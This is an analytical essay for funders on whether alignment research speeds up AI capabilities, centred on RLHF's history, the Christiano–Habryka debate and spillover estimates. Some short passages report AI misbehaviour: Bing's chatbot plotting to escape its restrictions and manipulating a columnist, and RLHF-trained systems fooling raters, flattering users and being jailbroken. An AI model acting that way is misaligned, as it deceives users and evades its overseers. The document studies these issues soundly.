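Professional rewards also favor work that could speed up capabilities. Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague says that in early 2023 the group discussed giving models a scratchpad to think on and building software to help them act as agents. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group published nothing about them and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit for this, and for some time it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A funder who notices only published results will tend to reward groups that pursue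 and publish such ideas.

### Warnings attract people who want to build it

People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe are usually also arguing that it could be extremely powerful. Some listeners take in only the claim about power. Others accept the danger and decide that careful people like themselves should build it first.

Guest and colleagues note that concern about large-scale risks played a part, to varying degrees, in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shane Legg gave talks on the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei was the lead author of an early research agenda for AI safety, led the scaling of GPT-3 at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic. Ngo complains that Amodei, by racing on behalf of OpenAI, helped create the problem that Anthropic now says it is racing to solve.

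It is harder to estimate how much these warnings sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Google and Facebook had their own large AI laboratories. Because computing power was becoming cheaper for everyone, Ngo rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models. Safety-minded founders may also have done some good. One commenter credits them with making concern about the risk respectable, since campaigners for a pause can now quote the heads of the leading companies.

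Guest and colleagues expect another warning to have little effect today, because the potential power of AI already gets so much public attention. The three foundings are consistent with this, since those warnings reached talented or wealthy people who had not heard the idea before, and few such people are left. How a warning is framed still matters. Guest and colleagues advise against dwelling on military uses in some settings, because officials often treat national security as a contest and may care more about who builds a risky system than whether anyone makes it safe.

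### A critic from inside the field

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, draws these routes together in *What just happened?* He argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing frontier AI over the past decade, in the name of safety, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. In 2024 he was still trying to define alignment research, but by August 2026 he had concluded that it was time to abandon the term as a rallying cry.

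Besides WebGPT and work on human feedback, his main cases are these:

- At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in large part on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. The effort to train GPT-3 grew to 10,000 graphics chips.
- DeepMind had paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which was important for the later Gemini models.
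- Anthropic's first paper aimed to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers had to build the assistant before they could align it, and Ngo finds it absurd that they described building a predecessor of Claude as tackling alignment directly.

Ngo blames a habit of reasoning about small effects. Each researcher could say that someone else would do the work anyway, but that person was often another safety-minded researcher at a rival company. People also argued for removing overhangs, which meant using up the easy gains now so that later progress would be slower. Ngo objects that they said this about better algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. If people speed up every input on these grounds, nothing is left to slow AI down. He compares people who argue this way to investors who know the market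 is in a bubble and are sure they will sell in time.

Marks gave the most substantial reply. He found many of the cases convincing and said that if people who reasoned as he does had made things worse, he ought to change course. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. Today's models cause far less havoc than they could. They roughly write out their reasoning in text that people can monitor, and they can help with investigations that have no simple measure of success. Marks thinks that building AI from language models, as many safety researchers wanted, probably contributed a lot to this.

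Ngo answered that most of the good news was luck and that nobody can reliably work out what would otherwise have happened. This weakens his own case too, because without that comparison his history can show that alignment researchers sped up AI but not that they did more harm than good. He admits this, and says he is confident of a narrower claim, that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals (he calls this pessimization) should not have great power.

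Another commenter defended the overhang argument, saying its supporters had always agreed that working on capabilities now brings powerful AI sooner. They claimed that the final and most dangerous stretch would then go more slowly, because the world would have fewer chips when AI reached it. This would be true even if AI systems were improving themselves through software alone. Someone else replied that the dangerous stretch now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, which would be close to the worst possible timing.

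According to another comment, the safety community as a whole probably did not leave alignment worse off than if it had never existed, but it may well have left alignment worse off than if its members had stayed out of capabilities work. The second comparison is more useful to funders because they could nearly always support some other safety work.

The history has limits as evidence. Parts of it rest on memory and private conversations, and Ngo withdrew one example after publication. He had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale, but OpenAI had in fact held it back for about six months. Nearly all of his cases also involve people who were building or improving their own companies' main models. The cases give funders good reason to be wary of that kind of work, but much less reason to avoid funding, say, an outside group that tests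 models for dangerous abilities.

### Are guardrails safer to support?

One proposal for people worried about acceleration is to favour guardrails over work on goal-directedness. Guardrails, such as emergency shutdown, tests for dangerous abilities, and reporting of safety incidents, keep a system from doing the worst things it could do. Work on goal-directedness, such as training with human feedback, makes a system better at pursuing goals and so helps it do the best thing for its user. The reasoning is that nobody will pay much for a system that can't carry out instructions, even if it has an excellent off switch.

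This is a sensible rule of thumb, particularly for someone who would accept a long delay in building very powerful AI. It fails when a system can already carry out instructions and only the risk keeps it off the market, because any kind of research that makes the system safe enough to sell then earns the developer money. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle payments but fears that it will send money to the wrong people. A monitor that reliably stops bad payments is purely a guardrail, but it wins the developer a large customer.

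Guardrails also differ in how they affect the speed of AI development. The bank's monitor lets the developer sell more. A test for dangerous abilities can delay a release if the developer or a regulator will act on a bad result, and incident reports may deter customers. A funder worried about speed has more reason to back a guardrail that can stop a release than one that only makes releases easier.

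### Questions to put to a project

- Money: would the work make a product more attractive, or remove a fault that now stops customers, regulators or the company itself from using it?
- Tools: would AI developers use the result to speed up their own research, and would safety researchers gain as much from it?
- Ideas: could the findings help someone design or train a more capable model, and how easily could that person get the same help elsewhere?
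- Diverted resources: if the safety argument for the project turned out to be wrong, would the staff and computers end up improving a company's main models?
- Attention: who will hear about the work, and are they likelier to become more careful or to want to build the technology first?

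## Learn from the case of human-feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case for applying these questions. OpenAI published the method at each stage, and Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, later publicly defended it against a critic who thought it had done serious harm. Christiano and the critic both estimated how much RLHF had sped up AI development.

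### How the method works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements in place of a hand-written reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs such a function to score whatever the system does, and a system trained on a careless one can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Human judgements are useful for a task like a backflip because people can recognise a good one more easily than they can write a formula for it.

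1. People compare outputs. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every output a score.
3. Developers train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The second step makes the method feasible. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, but the reward model can score all of it after learning from a small sample.

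If the reward model gives output A a score of a and output B a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

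The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a system trained hard against it may produce outputs that score well but that people would dislike. When developers apply the method to language models, they therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. They train the model to maximise r − β × log(p/p₀), where r is the reward model's score for an answer, p is the probability the model now gives that answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero for an answer whose probability hasn't changed, while an answer that has become a hundred times likelier needs a higher score to offset its penalty.

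### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The idea of training AI on human feedback existed before it became well known. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the economic theory that people's choices reveal their goals, which machine-learning researchers were already using in the 2000s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, but made it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

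Human raters watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and usually chose the one they preferred within five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The system learned most of the standard tasks with between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour.

Moving from robots to text took longer. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes a first attempt with a language model in mid-2017, which didn't look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team that finished its first language-model project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

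The product version was InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers of this kind, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt in a larger set. Finally, the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the model further with reinforcement learning.

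Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

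The improvement also took little computing. For the largest model, the two training stages together used less than 2% of what had gone into GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

But the comparison measured which answers people liked, not how much the models knew or how well they reasoned. The small InstructGPT did slightly worse on a truthfulness benchmark than a GPT-3 of the same size. Much of RLHF's effect was to make GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use without a carefully built prompt.

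OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small changes in the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies. OpenAI had finished the main training of the underlying GPT-3.5 series model early in 2022, and released the chatbot that November as a free research preview.

### Why Christiano did the work

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge a system's actions and train it to take actions they rate highly. He never expected the basic version to be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to correct. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so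 they weren't interested in these deeper problems.

His main argument is that basic solutions have to exist before people can work productively on harder ones. A researcher who wants to fix a speculative failure of RLHF will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure. Building it also shows which of the feared failures are real.

He also argues that later proposals need the same components. In debate and in recursive reward modelling (where AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems), the AI still learns a reward from a costly human judge. He thinks a community that avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful would end up with no engineering experience when it needed some.

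These reasons don't apply to all RLHF work. Christiano says that improving the method is not automatically alignment work, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He also accepts that if the whole approach can't work, most of the benefits he claims aren't real.

As for the harm, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He estimates that it sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He calls these figures wild guesses, though they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

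### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on the post that he was "very confused" by Christiano's view that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control.

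Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mainly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% because of a report that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of launching.

Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had built it to talk directly to the public and made it easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that training on good sample dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

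The two of them eventually gave estimates in weeks, which are easy to confuse with Christiano's estimate of his own effect.

| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment and rivalry that followed ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

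Only the last two rows estimate roughly the same quantity, and neither isolates the effect of RLHF. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figure implies that the method's effect was 4 to 8 weeks. The effect of the people who developed it was smaller if others would have developed it a little later.

### Where the difference comes from

At first Christiano found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He argued that if ChatGPT deserved that much credit, so did GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things, and the total would far exceed the amount by which AI investment could have varied.

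Much of this disagreement was about what counts as AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably agree. Another commenter thought this total was too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies. If so, $10 billion would be a 20% increase, which would matter far more but is also harder to believe.

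Christiano thought that a 2–5% rise in total investment might bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Habryka's figure is larger mostly because he counted each dollar that ChatGPT attracted as three to five dollars, since he expected that money to go much more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's figure comes from a small chance that ChatGPT changed the race enormously, and from further investment that the first $10 billion might draw in. Habryka admitted that he was hugely uncertain about how to weigh different kinds of spending.

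He worried more about the rivalry than about the number of weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and thought regulation would be harder to pass with both companies committed to AI. A commenter suggested it might instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors and a series of startling products might increase public support for regulation. An estimate in weeks doesn't account well for either possibility.

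They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the work. Christiano was sure that RLHF would have come sooner or later. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used it or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted an example of an RLHF team with no links to Christiano's, but the only other laboratory he could name was Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow is also weak evidence for Christiano's view, since Irving led it.

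Habryka also recalled that people who defended RLHF on the grounds that companies would do it anyway had claimed that their own work on it made a difference. But to the extent that companies would have done the work anyway, both its benefits and its harms are smaller.

Christiano answers that doing RLHF early let researchers start sooner on the next problem, while the method was worth little to companies, which would have adopted it later once it was worth a lot. This argument is coherent, but it works only if researchers could make progress on the next problem in the time they gained. Christiano volunteered that for the most part they couldn't, which weakens his case more than anything Habryka said about money. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of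 magnitude. Most of the follow-up work didn't succeed until models had grown well beyond GPT-3. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches suited to smaller models.

On the size of the effect, Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks seems the better guess for the release, because it doesn't depend on a large multiplier that nobody can check. But both estimates are in weeks, and neither is precise enough for a funder to base a decision on the difference.

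### Bing as a test of the alternative

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023), the chatbot argued with users, plotted ways to escape its restrictions and urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his marriage for it. Besides any value as a public warning, the episode looked like a natural experiment on how much RLHF mattered. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on supervised fine-tuning. Habryka concluded that the next best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, so RLHF must have mattered a great deal.

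Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, a fault he didn't see in an earlier OpenAI model or in Google's LaMDA chatbot, neither of which was trained with RLHF.

Bing and ChatGPT differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of RLHF. Bing's chatbot read live search results, which soon included articles about its own odd behaviour. Microsoft was in a hurry, and Engadget describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to launch without further training. It is also uncertain whether Bing launched without RLHF, because a later *New Yorker* article described Microsoft using the method on its version of GPT-4, though perhaps only after the launch.

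The time available supports the opposite conclusion. Users in India had called a test version rude in November 2022, according to the news report *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, so Microsoft had some months to fix the problem and didn't. But "unviable" was too strong. Fortune (2023) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told reporters the company might limit the length of conversations. Microsoft did so and kept the service running.

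Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI provide better evidence. They compared their finished model with one of the same size that had only supervised training, and raters preferred the finished model about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but not obviously large enough to determine whether the model would succeed or fail as a product.

In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. Schulman thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, but that several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have got "pretty close" with real work. He also recalled that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, which came out of its main reinforcement-learning effort, were sometimes "pretty unhinged". So a model could go through that process and still misbehave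 much as Bing's did. Schulman credited much of ChatGPT's steadier behaviour to the chat format, because the people writing and rating answers had a clear idea of how a helpful assistant should act.

One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that supervised training might be nearly as good as RLHF at producing good answers but worse at preventing bad ones. That would explain why Christiano saw modest differences in ordinary comparisons while Habryka saw a commercial bottleneck, since a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers. On the whole, the evidence suggests that companies could have used a careful substitute for RLHF, but only with more effort and probably some delay.

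### What RLHF has contributed since

By 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Developers could adjust the reward model when a product produced unwanted outputs.

RLHF kept making products better, too. By May 2024, the current GPT-4 was about 100 points above the original on a chess-style rating scale, which means it would be expected to win about 64% of comparisons. Schulman told Patel that most of this gain came from post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Post-training also includes better data and repeated rounds of user feedback, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Still, it suggests that Christiano was right to expect RLHF to matter more to companies over time.

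The method's faults mostly come from training a system on what people approve of, which isn't always what is good.

- ChatGPT was long-winded at its launch, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.
- In one experiment, raters watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping it.
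- In another, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors.
- Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong and tell users what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this flattery RLHF causes, since models without it show the same tendency.

RLHF has not stopped users from tricking models into ignoring their restrictions either. It can also make deliberate misuse easier. When asked to produce toxic text, InstructGPT gave much more toxic responses than GPT-3 did, because its training had prioritized helpfulness.

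Casper and colleagues think better practice could fix many of these faults, such as careless raters. They consider others fundamental, including people's inability to judge very difficult work and how easily a system can mislead them. Christiano predicted such problems and wanted a working version of RLHF partly so that people could study them. The work made that possible, as he hoped, but it also put the same faults into products before anyone knew how to remove them.

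### Using the case to judge other projects

People discuss RLHF because its commercial effect was so large, and a funder who took it as typical would overestimate the harm from most alignment research. It was cheap, improved performance on almost any task, and fixed faults that customers could see. A university project to find out whether a model withholds information from its users might still speed up AI, but RLHF's 4 to 8 weeks would be a poor starting estimate. RLHF is a much closer comparison for a company team making AI agents more dependable.

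The case also shows how researchers can misjudge the commercial value of their work. Habryka recalls, though he says he may be misremembering, that Christiano doubted that a lack of RLHF was holding products back, because otherwise more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. But five years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, and for most of that time companies put little effort into a method they would all soon depend on. A lack of commercial interest today is therefore weak evidence that a method will stay unprofitable.

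We can't tell from the estimates whether RLHF was worth it, because nobody has measured its benefits on the same scale. Early RLHF was worth a few weeks if it gave researchers a real start on the harder problems, but not if they had to wait for larger models anyway. So when applicants justify a commercially useful project by the safety research it will make possible, a funder should ask whether that research can begin with the models available now, because if it can't, little is lost by waiting.

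## Estimate the size of the spillover

Christiano and Habryka needed a long exchange to reach estimates in weeks for ChatGPT, and a funder with twenty proposals can't do the same for each one. In 2023 Christiano also offered a quicker calculation, which uses only three numbers to express the harm safety research does by speeding up AI as a share of the research's benefits.

### Christiano's formula

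- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- C is how much worse a month of faster capabilities is than a month of faster safety research is good.

The harm as a share of the benefit is A × B × C. To see why, take one month of work by everyone in AI, which advances capabilities by one month. If A is 10%, the safety researchers would contribute about a tenth of that progress if they all switched to capabilities. Because they work on safety instead, they have only a fraction B of that effect, so if B is 10%, they advance capabilities by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours. They also advance safety research by a full month. If C is 10, advancing capabilities by those seven hours does as much harm as a tenth of a month of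 safety research does good, so the harm is 10% of the benefit.

Christiano put A at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research, and guessed 10% for B and 10 for C. He expected most disagreement to be about B. He thought many people in the field would put it at 100%, and that some would put the alignment research they considered good at ten times direct work.

| B | Cost if A is 1% | Cost if A is 10% |
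|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% of the benefit | 10% of the benefit |
| 100% | 10% of the benefit | Equal to the benefit |
| 1,000% | Equal to the benefit | Ten times the benefit |

The bottom row describes people who speed up capabilities ten times as much by trying to make AI safe as they would by trying to make it powerful. That could be true of a theorist whose only alternative was routine engineering, but it is an unlikely average for a whole field. Christiano suspected that people who reach such conclusions mostly doubt that the research helps with safety at all. If a project delivers a tenth of the safety progress its supporters expect, the harm from speeding up capabilities is ten times as large relative to the safety benefit, even if B was right.

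The value of C depends on what else people do to prepare before powerful AI arrives. Suppose safety research is one of ten equally useful kinds of preparation, alongside others such as writing laws and securing data centres. If powerful AI arrives a month sooner, the world loses a month of all ten. Christiano thought C had been much lower in the past, when people were doing little useful preparation, and would rise as more people responded to AI.

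A and C are the same for every project, so a reviewer only has to estimate B and compare it with 1/(A × C). If A is 10% and C is 10, a project does more harm than good when B is above 100%. B should be an average over possible outcomes. An unusual theoretical project with a 1% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by a year would bring it forward by 3.7 days on average, about the same as a mainstream project with a 50% chance of bringing it forward by a week.

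### Why Christiano's own estimate is about 1%

These inputs put the harm at 1–10% of the benefit, but the assumptions behind them are uneven. Setting C to 10 assumes that safety research is only a tenth of what makes AI safer, while capabilities research is assumed to be everything that brings powerful AI closer. Faster chips, product experience and a growing supply of trained engineers also bring it closer, and Christiano put research at less than 30% of the total. Multiplying by 0.3 lowers the range to 0.3–3%, and he settled on about 1%.

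He also argued against avoiding whole subjects. He thought that if safety researchers gave up the 30% of topics most likely to advance capabilities, they would lose much more than 30% of their output, because they would crowd into the remaining topics, where each extra person adds less and people duplicate each other's work. He guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as doing less of everything.

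A small example supports part of this. Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten equally promising topics, and doubling the staff on a topic raises its output by only 19%. Sending 30 of them home reduces total output by about 9%. Closing three topics and moving those 30 people to the other seven reduces it by about 23%. With equal, independent topics, the loss from closing three of the ten is always less than 30%. It can be larger only if the closed topics are better than average or the others depend on them. Both are plausible, since work on the most capable systems tends to be useful for safety and for products. Even at 23%, researchers would be giving up far more than the 1–10% they were trying to save.

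### Do small gains compound?

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, was much more pessimistic in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the post that prompted Christiano's calculation. Conjecture argued that progress often looks exponential, so a small push early on can have large effects later. A graph in the post showed two rising curves, with the accelerated one reaching lethal AI well before the other.

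Plain exponential growth doesn't behave like this. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% today. It will then be 10% higher on every later date than it would have been. The absolute gap widens, from 10 points when the level would have been 100 to 100 points when it would have been 1,000. But growing by 10% always takes about seven weeks, so every later milestone arrives that much sooner. More generally, if capability grows as e^(gt), multiplying it by k brings each later level forward by ln(k)/g, no matter when the discovery happens. One critic also noticed that the "small" increase on Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe.

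Early gains matter more if growth is faster than exponential, which could happen if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. In the simplest such model, hyperbolic growth, capability approaches infinity at a finite date, and raising capability by 10% cuts the time left by about 9%. That is 11 months if the date is ten years away, but only five weeks if it is one year away. On this model, Conjecture's worry made more sense in the 2010s than it does now, although a week near that date may be worth more than a week in the 2010s.

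Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would quickly add up. Safety progress would add up too, and A × B × C already counts both across the whole field. The warning is a better objection to the argument that someone else would soon have made the same discovery. If a hundred researchers each set their own effect to zero for that reason, their estimates add up to zero, however large their combined acceleration is.

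Whoever estimates the spillover may also be biased. Conjecture pointed out that money and prestige favour capabilities work, and that any group can act without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group may go ahead even if all the rest think it unwise. It wanted an overwhelming case before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment. That standard would rule out a lot of useful research, but a funder can reduce the bias by getting an estimate of B from someone other than the applicant.

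### Does alignment need long, unbroken work?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress leaves out the scarcest resource, which is time for work that people can only do in sequence. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which hiring more people doesn't shorten.

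If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve alignment. A project that brings it forward by two years leaves only 24, which is too few for the work that must be done in sequence, so alignment fails even if the project completes all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares thinks this describes many people who say their work produces two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress.

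As evidence, Soares notes that general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each took someone years of concentrated thought, and that fields sometimes need a new generation before they can drop a bad framework. He expects research that observes how models behave to be easy to divide among many people, and research that needs new concepts to be hard to divide.

Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment progress is serial while capabilities progress is parallel, and said Soares had offered no real evidence for it. That is a little harsh, since Soares did give examples, but they come from mathematics and theoretical physics. A commenter pointed out that engineering can go much faster when a country at war puts enough people on it. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another participant asked whether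 capabilities research also has serial chains. If it does, safety researchers who contribute only to the parallel part of capabilities research hardly bring powerful AI closer.

Even if Soares is right about the chains, losing two years matters in his model only if it prevents a chain from being finished in time. For a 25-year chain, the loss is fatal if powerful AI is 26 years away, but harmless if it is 40 years away. It also makes no difference if powerful AI is ten years away, because nobody could have finished the chain anyway. When little time is left, the argument supports a long pause, or finding a way to shorten the chains (perhaps with AI researchers). It gives much less reason to turn down a project that shortens the time left by a few days.

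### The overhang argument

Christiano also put numbers on the argument that using up an overhang now slows progress later. If a discovery made AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would, investors would still need time to raise money, manufacturers to build chips, and companies to train people and develop products. He found it plausible that powerful AI would then arrive only half a year sooner, because slower progress later would make up the other half year.

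If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the half-year returned is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 present year, so the gain cancels the loss. More generally, the net loss per year of acceleration is 1 − r × v, where r is the share of the time that comes back and v is the value of later time relative to present time. A quarter of the loss remains if r is 0.5 and v is 1.5, and 60% remains if r is 0.2 and v is 2.

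He expected time to be more valuable later, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and other people would take the risks more seriously. He still thought faster progress had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, but he believed the harm was smaller than people assumed.

For the argument to hold, several things have to be true:

- Somebody would have used the hidden ability anyway, before AI became very dangerous.
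- Something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress afterwards. If the hidden ability is all that separates present systems from catastrophe, using it early gives nothing back.
- The discovery doesn't attract money or ideas that loosen those other limits.
- People use the later time well.

ChatGPT did badly on the third condition because investment and rivalry followed its release. The argument is stronger for a simple technique such as chain-of-thought prompting, which others would soon find once they needed it.

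*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that allows a rough check on the half-year figure. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the developer does. If the developer stops capabilities research for the first 12 months and then returns to full speed, it finishes only 5.2 months late, because it restarts with four times the computing power. More than half of the delay disappears. A year's head start would presumably shrink by a similar proportion, which is close to Christiano's guess. But Gan assumes that computing power grows regardless of how well AI is doing, which stopped being true after ChatGPT.

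Gan's results give less support to the idea that later time is worth more. He takes his main numbers, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing AI development. He treats these numbers as judgements rather than estimates. In the basic version of his model, a month's pause is most valuable at the start of the takeoff period, because whatever researchers learn then lowers the risk from that point on. After about month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the existing system is already dangerous and there is little further danger left to prevent.

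The best time for a year-long pause moves to month 9 if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn at the start stops being useful. Higher productivity alone doesn't move it, and fading knowledge alone moves it only to month 2. So time shortly before the dangerous period may well be twice as valuable, though time at the very end of that period may have no value.

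### The headcount argument

People who run or fund training programmes sometimes answer worries about spillover by pointing to the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 new people into each field. The totals become 10,500 and 1,500, so the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

But both fields have grown, and the ratio takes no account of lost time. If progress is proportional to headcount, safety research now moves 50% faster and capabilities research 5% faster. Each month, the world gains half a month of safety research and loses a twentieth of a month. With C at 10, that twentieth is also worth half a month of safety research, and the programme only breaks even. (With Christiano's correction for chips and other inputs, it comes out well ahead.)

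If the programme sends 500 people into capabilities and only 60 into safety, the ratio still improves slightly, to 9.9 to 1. But safety research speeds up by 6% and capabilities research by 5%, so with C at 10 the harm is about eight times the benefit. Judging the programme by the ratio assumes that C is 1.

Real programmes seem to do much better than either example. According to one analysis of alumni of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, 78% were doing alignment research, many of them independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. In later career data, safety jobs outnumbered capabilities jobs eight to one. At that ratio, with the same field sizes and C at 10, the benefit is eight times the harm. But these figures rely on job titles, and someone with a safety title may spend their time making a company's products more reliable.

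### The inputs in late 2026

A is hard to measure because companies' publications overstate the share of their research that goes to safety. Safety and reliability accounted for a fifth of corporate papers on generative AI in the count up to early 2025. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which classifies research by title, warns that a post on a company's website isn't comparable with an entry in an index of papers. As AI systems do more of the research, computing power becomes a better guide than papers or people. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. That estimate relied on rough labels, and Anthropic probably does more safety research than most companies. A range of 1–6% seems reasonable for the industry.

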